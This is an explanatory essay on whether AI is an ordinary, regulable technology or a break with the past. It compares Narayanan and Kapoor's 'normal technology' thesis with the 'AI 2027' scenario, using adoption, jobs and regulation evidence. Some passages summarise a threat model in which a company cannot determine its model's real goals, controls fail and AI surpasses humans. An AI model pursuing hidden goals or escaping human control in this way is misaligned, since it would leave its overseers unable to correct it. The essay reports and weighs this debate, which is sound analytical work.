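# Is AI an ordinary technology to be regulated, or a break in how humans relate to technology?

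## What the two views claim

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do what people once thought only a mind could do, such as holding a conversation or proving a theorem. Governments already regulate some of its uses. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices that rely on AI, and the European Union's AI Act puts strict requirements on high-risk systems. The dispute is over what kind of thing these governments are regulating. On the ordinary-technology view, AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy can use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. On this view, people should understand and govern AI as they have electricity or the internet. On the break view, AI departs from the way humans have long related to technology, and the history of earlier machines is a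 poor guide to it.

Two long texts published within weeks of each other in April 2025 gave the dispute its present form. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then surpasses people at everything. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a future in which AI changes the economy over decades and remains under human control. Farrell, in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, notes that the two texts provoked much debate and that the journalist Ezra Klein took them to represent its two sides. When Klein interviewed Narayanan in October 2026 (*Intelligence Isn't Power*, The Ezra Klein Show), the question was still whether AI is an "alien mind" or is similar enough to past revolutions that they offer a road map.

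### Models, agents and the terms for what might follow

Most of the systems at issue are language models. A language model is an artificial neural network, a vast array of adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output. Its developers first train it to predict text, using about as much text as there is on the internet, and then train it to follow instructions. Nobody programs its behaviour line by line. A company can write down the goals and rules it wants the model to follow and train the model on them, but, as Kokotajlo and colleagues stress, it then has to judge from how the model behaves whether the training worked. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions such as running code or using websites.

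The philosopher Dan Williams reviews how quickly these systems have improved in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). One common measure is the length of the software tasks that the best systems complete in half of their attempts, where length means the time skilled people need for the same tasks. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. In 2026, AI systems found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. In November, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

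The debate has its own terms for systems beyond these. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk and signed in November 2025 by writers of both texts, defines strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can learn, adapt and act on its own at least as well as top humans in virtually everything. Its shorthand for this is "humans in the cloud". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, so that each improvement helps produce the next. Something like this has begun. Williams cites an assessment by the research organisation METR that Anthropic's models have improved at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. How far this process can go is disputed.

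Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its makers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish misalignment from misuse, which requires a person with bad intentions, and from accidents, which require a malfunction. A misaligned system works as designed but acts against what its developer or user meant, because nobody managed to specify the objective completely and correctly. Both author teams agree that alignment is unsolved.

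### AI as an ordinary technology

Narayanan and Kapoor present their thesis as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a prescription for how to treat it. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and think this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They count electricity as normal too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they have no scheme for sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They also say there that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but that they kept "normal" to oppose what they call exceptionalism.

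The thesis rests on a claim about causes. Researchers invent a method, firms turn it into products, people and organisations decide to use them, and use then spreads and deepens through diffusion, often only after workplaces and laws have changed. Benefits and harms arrive with deployment, late in this chain, so people can intervene at many points, and the speed of progress in the laboratory matters less than it seems to. The two authors accept that a new breakthrough therefore should not count against the thesis, nor a disappointing model in its favour. The thesis should instead be tested against evidence about adoption and control. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

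Their scope is narrower than the title suggests. They leave out military AI, describe what they consider the median outcome, and say they don't know what comes after the world they describe. They also reject the usual concept of superintelligence as incoherent. They argue that intelligence has no single scale, and that what matters for society is power, the ability to change one's environment, which humans have always drawn from their tools. In their view, AI is not more intelligent in any useful sense than people acting with its help.

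Scott Alexander, a co-author of the 2027 scenario, answers with a parody in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He writes that size has no single scale either, and that a human standing on a train is in some sense larger than the train, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a human. The parody refutes the complaint about measurement but leaves open whether a human working with AI contributes anything. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess, a person paired with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. They expect few real tasks to resemble chess, and they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interest. This disagreement is about facts, so evidence could settle it.

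### Three kinds of break

People who think that AI breaks with the past have at least three different things in mind.

The practical break is that AI stops being a tool under human control and becomes an actor with its own power. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses its own models to speed up its research. The first makes progress on algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and a successor makes it three times as fast. By March 2027 the company runs 200,000 copies of a model that codes better than any human, though bottlenecks elsewhere limit the overall speedup to a factor of four. Its safety staff cannot determine the model's real goals, but the work continues. Within the year AI surpasses all humans at all tasks. The forecasters chose 2027 as the single most likely year, but they always thought a later date was more likely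 than not. By November 2025, three of them gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

This story doesn't require a sudden jump. Alexander insists that the model behind it contains no discontinuities, only very fast growth, and compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every millimetre but too steep to ski. The break is in the position people end up in relative to AI. Williams similarly separates direction from speed and scale. He argues that the expectation of imminent self-improvement, superintelligence and social transformation combines views about both at each step, and that the best sceptical arguments he knows of bear only on speed and scale.

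The relational break is that people deal with AI as a partner or an other, whereas they used earlier devices, like a hammer, or looked through them, like a pair of spectacles. For example, Williams recounts on the *Conspicuous Cognition Podcast* that in 2026 the biologist Richard Dawkins spent three days talking with an instance of Claude, named it Claudia, and told it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" Many people mocked him, but whether he was right hardly matters to the relational break, which is a claim about how people behave towards the machine. Narayanan and Kapoor do not deny that claim. In a footnote to their essay, they set aside whether an individual user should think of a system as a tool or as an intern, a co-worker or a tutor, and limit their thesis to AI's place in society.

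The claim of a conceptual break is that, because of AI, inherited concepts such as human, machine, author or agent no longer classify the cases they used to. Rees (2022) argued this in *Non-Human Words*, using the early language model GPT-3 as his example, and again in *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture*, a 2025 interview with the magazine Noema. He says that since the 1630s Europeans have divided the world into humans, who have intelligence and an inner life, and machines, which are closed mechanisms. They then built much of their vocabulary for being human (creativity, freedom, understanding) on that division. Older AI programs fitted it because they did only what engineers had written into them, and so were tools. Systems that learn from data can handle situations they have never encountered. Rees says they have a sort of agency without being alive or having an inner life as people have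 understood it, so they fit neither category. A reader who thinks agency requires an inner life will reply that Rees has stretched the term and that the old division stands.

### Five claims that travel together

Each view is a bundle of answers to five questions.

1. What kind of thing is AI? Narayanan and Kapoor call it a tool. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect something closer to a workforce, and then a power, with aims that its makers did not choose.
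2. How fast do its effects come? Over decades, on the ordinary-technology view; on the view behind the 2027 scenario, within a few years of AI automating AI research.
3. Does it stay under control? Narayanan and Kapoor expect that it will, and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling it. The scenario's authors expect other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, unless someone has solved alignment.
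4. Does existing law fit it? Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, along with regulation sector by sector. Fear of superintelligence gives people a reason to prefer nonproliferation, that is, limits on who may obtain powerful AI at all.
5. What does it do to human self-understanding? Rees thinks it undoes a picture nearly 400 years old. Narayanan and Kapoor scarcely raise the matter.

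The answers need not match. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader may coherently accept one and doubt the other. Someone might expect hospitals to take twenty years to reorganise around AI and still think that a laboratory could lose control of a model next spring. Rees affirms the conceptual break but has no interest in the practical one; he thinks of AI as "a relation", not as an autonomous entity competing with people. Whether AI is a normal technology may also change over time. In the joint statement, both teams accept that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI built and deployed within the next decade would not be one.

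The step from the first question to the fourth needs the most care because people take it readily. A course page at Aalborg University, for example, says Denmark can rely more on adapting its existing rules if AI is normal, but may need entirely new institutions if AI is exceptional. The vocabulary used for AI makes this step easier. In September 2026 President Trump urged the United Nations General Assembly to speak of "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, and Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, replied that such terms misdirect public concern and derail policy. The inference also depends on the assumption that familiar rules can govern only familiar things.

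### Regulable and unprecedented

Regulation means the rules and oversight public authorities use to steer what people and firms do. Narayanan and Kapoor list its usual instruments: standards, audits and inspections, which govern process; liability, which addresses outcomes; and labels and certificates, which give buyers information they could not find for themselves. States also grant licences, control exports and sign treaties. Regulators can add a rule without inventing a new kind of rule. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, they added circuit breakers that halt trading, without having to reinvent financial law.

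| | Existing kinds of rule can govern it | Existing kinds of rule cannot govern it |
|---|---|---|
| **Continuous with earlier technology** | Electricity | Hard to fill; perhaps social media |
| **A break with earlier technology** | Nuclear weapons | An uncontrolled superintelligence |

Electricity transformed factories and homes, and societies managed it with safety codes and utility regulators. Nuclear weapons were a break in the scale of destruction, since no earlier device let a few people end a civilisation within hours. States have still restrained them with treaties, inspections and export controls, all of which existed before the bomb, though the restraint has been imperfect and came after an arms race.

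It is fair to object that nuclear weapons remained tools, so none of the three breaks applies to them. But there are other examples of a break that can be regulated. An AI companion that its user treats as a friend would be a relational break, and a law requiring the seller to disclose that the friend is a machine would be ordinary consumer protection. A second objection is harder to answer. The controls on nuclear weapons are a form of nonproliferation, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation cannot work for AI because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of building a given capability keeps falling. They think nuclear power is the better comparison for accidents in civilian use, because the harm from poor safety was local and no arms race followed. So nuclear weapons show that a break can be regulated, but they leave open whether AI could be.

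An uncontrolled superintelligence would, almost by definition, be a break that regulation could not contain. Rules work on people and organisations that courts can fine or shut down, so they cannot restrain a system that nobody can stop, though they can restrain its makers beforehand. This is why people who fear that outcome still ask for legislation, and why both teams in the joint statement want governments to watch for rapid AI progress that a company keeps secret.

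The remaining cell, a continuous technology that familiar kinds of rules fail to govern, is hard to fill because most people would take that failure as a sign that the technology was not so continuous after all. Social media is the best candidate. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that market forces arguably did not align the companies' revenues with the public good, that regulators moved slowly, and that researchers still cannot agree which harms to attribute to the recommendation algorithms. But they also note that nobody held car manufacturers responsible for safety in the car's early decades, and that the law later caught up. The law may still catch up with social media too.

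A stronger candidate is a process with no single culprit. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh uses the term "accumulative" for the risk that many AI-induced harms, each bearable on its own, gradually erode economic and political structures. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this erosion would threaten human survival, but they rank it above the catastrophes their opponents worry about and attribute it to people and firms using AI to pursue their own interests. Liability law requires a defendant and an injury that a court can trace to that defendant's conduct. Gradual erosion may provide neither, even if AI is an ordinary technology.

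## The argument that AI will spread slowly, like earlier technologies

Much of the case for treating AI as an ordinary technology depends on how quickly it changes the economy. Employers, courts and legislatures can adapt if the change takes decades, as they did with electricity, but they may not manage if it takes only a few years. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the change will take decades, however fast the models improve.

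### A long chain from capability to impact

The description, prediction and prescription in their thesis depend on one another. They predict that AI will keep spreading slowly because the slow steps lie outside the models, and they want people to keep control of those steps through law, professional norms and ordinary business caution. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their September 2025 restatement, says the thesis is as much a prescription as a prediction, since human choices could still bring about a radically different future, even the one in *AI 2027*. The prediction is therefore conditional on those choices. If a government abolished the safety rules that delay medical AI and hospitals then rushed to use it, they could fairly say that the government had ignored their advice and that they had not misjudged the technology.

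The restatement reduces the thesis to the causal chain from capability to impact, where people can intervene at each step. For example, a hospital can refuse to buy an AI product, and a regulator can demand a trial first. Many of the limits on AI's power are external to the system, so an AI does not remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think a breakthrough should not change anyone's mind about the thesis. When OpenAI's model GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025 and interest in the essay surged, they told new sympathisers that they might have misunderstood the thesis, which is that impacts will be slow even while capabilities advance rapidly.

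The title *AI as Normal Technology* deliberately omits "a" before "normal" because it refers to all of AI, including whatever succeeds language models, rather than one particular technology. The paper expects AI to bring large changes. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution and contrasts it with a hammer or a toothbrush.

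They regard the thesis as almost a tautology. The chain is hard to dispute, but their critics disagree that its steps will stay slow for AI.

### Four stages and what slows each

The chain's four stages are invention, innovation (turning a method into products), adoption and diffusion, and the essay gives reasons why each is slow.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that invention is slowed by the cost of computing hardware and by the habits of researchers, who crowd around popular ideas and neglected neural networks for decades. They also cite an analysis of over a billion citations, which found that new ideas had more trouble gaining attention in fields that published more papers. The limit on invention is the weakest of their speed limits, given the recent acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, but they say their argument holds even if progress in methods can speed up without bound.

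Innovation is slow where mistakes can do serious harm and nobody can simulate the task well. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through a loop, in which better driving allowed developers to collect better data, but this took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so developers may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each firm.

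In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Scott Alexander notes that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice. If AI needs decades, he argues, it is because AI learns inefficiently from data, and nothing guarantees that it always will. This is a good argument about how quickly AI could learn to drive, but a weaker one about how quickly a manufacturer could prove that its cars are safe. The manufacturer must still show that they rarely kill anyone, and measuring a rare event takes many miles of driving.

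At the adoption stage, people have to learn what a product is good for and change their habits. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence that adoption is slow, but they also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. A change in the product removed a barrier that had looked like human habit, and developers may be able to remove others the same way.

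Diffusion is the hardest stage to speed up because it often requires many parties to coordinate. The two authors cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious to everyone.

### Electric factories and a sepsis alarm

The historical model for this argument is electrification. The economic historian Paul David found that the productivity benefits of electric power took decades to appear. In Narayanan and Kapoor's retelling, electric dynamos were widespread for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, but the gains did not show up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who switched to electricity saved little. A steam-powered factory had run its machines from one engine through shafts and belts, and replacing the engine left the rest of the layout unchanged. The gains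 came when owners redesigned the whole building around the production line, which was possible because each machine could have its own electric motor. Firms also had to experiment to learn how to organise such a factory, and they began to hire and train people differently because workers now had more autonomy.

AI resembles electricity more in the reorganisation it requires than in the equipment. A firm that adopts AI can usually run it on the computers it already has, so it does not have to wait for an old building to wear out. It may still have to rearrange who does what, which took a long time with electricity. But a capable AI system might help a firm reorganise around it, which an electric motor could not do. Alexander expects this kind of help, and if he is right, the delay should be shorter than the history of electricity suggests.

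The second example concerns safety. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 applications that use machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor think a major reason is that it is hard to foresee how a complex model will fail. For example, Epic, which sells medical records software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

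Epic's developers trained the model on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat sepsis, so the model could score well on historical records by detecting that a doctor already suspected the disease. But a useful alarm has to come before the doctor suspects anything, when there is no prescription to detect. The company's tests could not expose the error because the test records also included the prescriptions.

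Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why caution is reasonable in medicine, and therefore why AI spreads slowly there. But these hospitals started using the tool before anyone discovered how badly it performed. The case is good evidence that complex models are hard to test, but weaker evidence that institutions wait until the testing is done.

### How much people use AI

The essay's main evidence about language models came from a survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. In August 2024 they collected about 5,000 responses from an online panel of Americans aged 18 to 64, weighted to match the government's monthly labour survey. They found that 39.4 percent used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and that 10.6 percent of workers used it for work every day. They estimated that AI assisted between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of all work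 hours, based on how many days and for how long users said they used it at work. If AI makes people 25 percent more productive at a task, the median in five randomised studies, labour productivity would rise by 0.125 to 0.875 percent.

Both sides can cite the survey by Bick and colleagues. Generative AI had reached about 40 percent of adults two years after its first mass-market product, compared with 20 percent for the internet after two years and 20 percent for the personal computer after three. However, most of the lead over the computer came from use at home, and the survey found similar adoption rates at work for the two technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a chatbot costs far less to try than a computer did in the 1980s.

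Those figures are now history. By November 2025 overall use had risen to 54.6 percent, as Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) reported in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives later results from the same series of surveys. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of workers who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2 to 39.2 percent. The share of work hours it assisted rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent. (The economists have since changed their estimates for 2024, so the older range of 0.5 to 3.5 percent is not the starting point of this series.)

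If the share of work hours assisted by AI keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach half in about 35 years, but if it keeps rising by the same proportion, it will get there in about eight. The slower projection fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will spread slowly, and the faster one would count against it. Two years of data are not enough to tell which extrapolation is better.

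AI has also spread unevenly, which an average doesn't show. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they did, and which of those they used AI for. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". More than a fifth of workers use AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70 percent use it in only one out of six, and no single task reaches that level. Clerical workers use AI less than their kind of work would lead one to expect. The economists suggest that compliance and privacy rules may be part of the reason, which is the kind of barrier Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. But people with more experience of AI also use it for more of their tasks, which suggests that workers may come to use it more widely even if the models don't change.

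The hours also don't measure how much people rely on AI's output. The research group Epoch AI surveyed workers for *One in five workers delegate work to AI*. Respondents said that AI rarely does most or all of a task, but a fifth of employed adults had given it at least one task that they used to hand to a colleague or contractor. Workers accepted about two thirds of its output with minimal revision.

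### Productivity and jobs

Workers in the national survey also estimate how many extra hours they would have needed without AI. By the second quarter of 2026, the hours saved equaled 2.2 percent of all work hours, up from 1.6 percent in 2024. These are workers' own guesses, and a worker who saves an hour may not spend it working. If firms had turned every saved hour into output, productivity would be a little over 2 percent higher than without AI, or about 0.6 percentage points a year over the three and a half years since ChatGPT appeared.

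An effect of that size would be valuable and easy to miss. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the growth of output per hour in American business at 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year since 1947, but only 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. In the third quarter alone, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020, but quarterly figures fluctuate widely. Growth has thus picked up to roughly its long-run average. AI may be part of the reason, but the Bureau also finds that growth has averaged 2.3 percent since the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

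The figures on jobs are more striking, and harder to interpret. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would suggest. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers have mostly cut jobs by not hiring, rather than by dismissing people. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings at entry level was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average, while in the economy as a whole it hardly moved.

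The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Its size also depends on the baseline. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, had earlier extended the 2015 to 2019 growth of a group of white-collar industries and arrived at a figure twice as large. Comparing graduates by their exposure to AI measures its effect more directly. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among the most AI-exposed new graduates, and their earnings by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. But some of those graduates presumably studied computing and would have faced the end of the technology companies' hiring boom even without AI.

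The missing jobs amount to about 4.5 percent of white-collar employment. If AI did cause most of them, it would have done so within four years of ChatGPT's release, which is quick compared with electricity. That would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who say in their guide that they expect larger effects on labour than most economists do, but it would weaken their claim that institutions have decades to adapt to AI's impacts.

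### Alexander's reply

Alexander thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. Shortly before he wrote, the social network X had released an untested update of its chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. He regards sepsis and crime predictors as outdated tools from the 2010s. A hospital that wanted one had to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the software to its records and train the staff, whereas a doctor can just open a language model and ask for advice. Alexander, who is a doctor himself, cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. He argues that AI is so general, and in some ways so much like a person, that people can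 consult it in their work the way a lawyer consults a paralegal.

The guide answers that deployment is not the same as diffusion. A company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people in a day, but that doesn't show how many of them use it, for how long or for what. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors use AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor also discount a popular chart showing ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. They say that it measured curious early users and that growth then slowed, with apparently 200 million users a year later. They concede that AI's arrival feels different. In the 1990s, people had years to get used to the internet while computers became cheaper, whereas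 now everyone has to decide about each new AI capability as soon as it exists.

The 2024 survey contains evidence for each side of this exchange. Far more workers used generative AI than one would expect from the few firms that had officially adopted it, so many must have started on their own, as Alexander says. But Bick and colleagues also found that 83 percent of workers whose employer encouraged AI used it, compared with only 7 percent of those whose employer did not. Employers may encourage AI where workers already want it, so this gap may exaggerate the employer's influence, but it is wide enough to suggest that institutions have more than a minor influence.

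Alexander has two further arguments that the usage figures do not answer. He doubts that hours of use measure importance, because the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could make a major decision after one conversation with a chatbot. He also says that most of the case in *AI 2027* rests on three groups of adopters: the AI companies, the government and the military. In his view, the usual barriers barely slow the companies, which know how to use AI and face little regulation. If they can use it to build something much more powerful, slow adoption by hospitals hardly matters. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better design will not remove the external bottlenecks, a dispute that belongs with the question of whether AI can escape human control. But Alexander's argument does show that gradual adoption across most of the economy is not evidence that every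 group adopts AI gradually.

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, published an essay predicting what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology eerily accurate and its predictions about social effects mostly wrong, and they report that Kokotajlo conceded the second point. This is only one forecast, but its mixed record is what one would expect if AI's capabilities are a poor guide to its social effects.

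### The test case of software engineering

Fast diffusion should appear first in software engineering, where AI is strongest, few regulations limit its use, and users like new tools. Anthropic reports that its model Claude writes over 90 percent of the company's code. For *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport surveyed more than 300 developers, and a majority described a shift from writing code to instructing AI agents. So the adoption stage can be very short. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) agree that adoption was exceptionally rapid but argue that engineers are keeping their jobs.

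They explain this by dividing the work into three layers, which they call a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Engineers decide what to build, write the code, and then test it, maintain it and take responsibility for it. AI has compressed the middle layer, writing the code. A company that boasts about the share of its code that AI writes is describing only that layer, which was never the bottleneck. In earlier studies, developers spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time on coding.

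The share of software work that consists of coding limits how much AI coding tools can raise output. If coding takes a share *s* of the work and AI makes it instantaneous, while everything else takes as long as before, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). At 9 percent this means a tenth more software, and at 61 percent about two and a half times as much. The essay cites a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more releases. Those results are consistent with coding being about a quarter of the work. In that case even instant coding would raise releases by only about 36 percent, which supports the essay's claim that most of the effect has already happened. The calculation is rough, since lines of code are a poor measure of progress and agents may write more code than necessary.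 The 30 percent gain is small compared with the eightfold increase in code, but the whole economy takes more than a decade to raise its output per hour by 30 percent.

The evidence on employment is mostly reassuring. When the payments company Block dismissed 4,000 people in February 2026, its founder credited AI, but later reporting found financial pressure and a workforce that had more than tripled during the pandemic. New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. By late May 2026 only one company had said yes, and it was laying off 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers affected. These filings depend on the companies' honesty. More importantly, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that layoffs are the wrong place to look, because firms that need fewer people stop hiring before they start firing. A study by Federal Reserve economists found that software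 engineering employment is still growing, but by about 3 percentage points a year less than it would have without AI. Over three and a half years, that slowdown would leave the profession roughly a tenth smaller than it would otherwise have been.

AI has not replaced engineers, but it seems to have reduced demand for new ones. This is consistent with the sandwich but harder to reconcile with the essay's title, which also predicts that AI won't replace them. The essay predicts that cheaper software will increase demand so much that employment may rise, and precedent supports this. According to DeLong, in *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development*, the United States had 500,000 computer programmers in 1995. By 2025 it had 250,000, along with 2.25 million software developers, whose work is broader.

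Whether the precedent holds depends on the outer layers, decisions and delivery. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that once AI can make a given decision, every competitor can use it to do so, and the decisions worth paying for move to a higher level, where people still make them. This assumes there will always be a higher level at which people are better than AI. For delivery, they rely on accountability. They argue that today's agents are too unreliable for a team to ship important code that nobody understands, and that if agents become reliable, society can still choose to hold people responsible. But holding people responsible is a recommendation, and firms under competitive pressure may not follow it.

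### What would count against each side

Narayanan and Kapoor allow decades for AI to spread, so almost any figure from its first few years can be made to fit their view. If AI follows the timetable of electric power, little economic effect should be visible by 2026. Their view needs tests that it could fail sooner, and one is available in software, the profession they chose as their example. If software releases began to rise as fast as lines of code, the constraints beyond writing code would be weakening. If hospitals or banks let AI agents make consequential decisions without review, and kept doing so after the first accidents, that would be evidence against the claim that safety concerns limit the speed of adoption. In the wider economy, several years of productivity growth at twice the historical rate would be hard to reconcile with gradual impact. So would job losses on the scale described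 in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026), an article about scenarios from Anthropic in which the losses come within four years. Narayanan has also claimed that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, and a single event could refute that claim.

Alexander's view could also prove wrong, though slow adoption in hospitals would not be enough to refute it. If models kept improving quickly until 2030 while the share of work hours assisted by AI stayed near 10 percent, he would be wrong that AI fits easily into every kind of work. But his central claim is about the AI companies, so the evidence against it would have to come from them. They already let AI write most of their code. Suppose they also gave it most of their research, and progress still returned to its earlier pace because experiments take time and computing power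 is scarce. The fastest adopters in the world would then have reached the kind of limit that Narayanan and Kapoor expect everyone to reach.

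## Regulating AI with the law used for other technologies

Slow diffusion would give governments time to act, but that helps only if their laws are suited to AI. People who see AI as an ordinary technology think they mostly are. Most law governs conduct, whatever tools people use, so fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud. Sector regulators apply the same standards to everything in their sector, whether or not it uses AI. Legislators step in where existing rules don't cover a case or lead to absurd results.

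A great deal of law therefore governs AI without mentioning it. Brundage and Bryson (2016), in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, called this "de facto AI policy" and included patents, research funding, liability and even minimum wages, since a higher minimum wage gives firms a reason to automate. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, finds that existing law does have gaps, but in specific areas. Maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, and many countries make it a crime to leave a car unattended. Legislators must amend such rules before autonomous ships and cars can operate, but Chesterman argues that AI does not require a complete overhaul of regulation.

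### Instruments and market failures

Economists justify much regulation by market failure, which occurs when firms and buyers acting in their own interest leave society worse off than it could be. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat lines and mines once competed by neglecting safety, because workers and passengers bore the consequences. They argue that such races end when the law makes companies bear those consequences. Regulators have several tools, and each corrects a different market failure.

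| Instrument | What it does | Market failure it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Product safety rules | Set minimum requirements for sale | Buyers cannot judge safety, and bystanders share the harm |
| Liability | Makes whoever causes harm pay for it | Companies leave others to bear the cost |
| Licensing | Requires permission, which the regulator can withdraw | Some harm is too great to compensate afterwards |
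| Inspection and audit | Let outsiders examine a company's practices | Companies can hide carelessness |
| Technical standards | Give an industry shared specifications | No single firm gains enough from writing them |
| Labelling and disclosure | Tell buyers and the public what the company knows | Sellers know more than buyers |
| Sector regulators | Keep expert staff for one industry | No single buyer would pay for the expertise |

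Liability is the most flexible of these because nobody has to foresee the harm and write a rule against it. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell explained when liability gives companies too little reason to be careful. Suppose a product causes harm *H* with probability *p*, victims can prove their case with probability *q*, and the company can pay at most *A*. The company expects to pay *p* × *q* × min(*H*, *A*), while the expected harm is *p* × *H*. If a company worth $10 billion risks causing $100 billion of harm, and victims can prove their case half the time, the company expects to pay only 5 percent of the expected harm.

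This helps explain why liability has done little about social media, where *q* is low because the harms are hard to trace. In a catastrophe, the company would be unable to pay for the damage. Either problem is a reason for rules that apply before anyone is hurt, and neither is unique to AI.

### Aircraft and driverless cars

Aviation regulators use nearly all of these instruments at once, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) uses aviation as its model of layered rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new aircraft before it flies, and further rules govern pilots, maintenance, passengers and landing sites. To get an airliner approved, its manufacturer must show that a failure that would destroy it is likely to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

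Narayanan and Kapoor report that aviation regulators have held AI to the existing standards and have not lowered them to encourage its use. These standards are harder for neural networks to meet than for conventional software. Engineers certify critical flight software largely by tracing the code back to written requirements, and the learned numbers in a neural network don't correspond to any requirement. Manufacturers therefore find it very hard to get approval for a neural network that controls an airliner. This is good for passengers, but the same standard would be far more disruptive in an industry that already relied on such networks.

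Aviation also shows how much these instruments depend on the regulator. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software that relied on a single sensor pushed their noses down. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. The system did correct itself, but only after the second crash, when regulators grounded the aircraft for well over a year.

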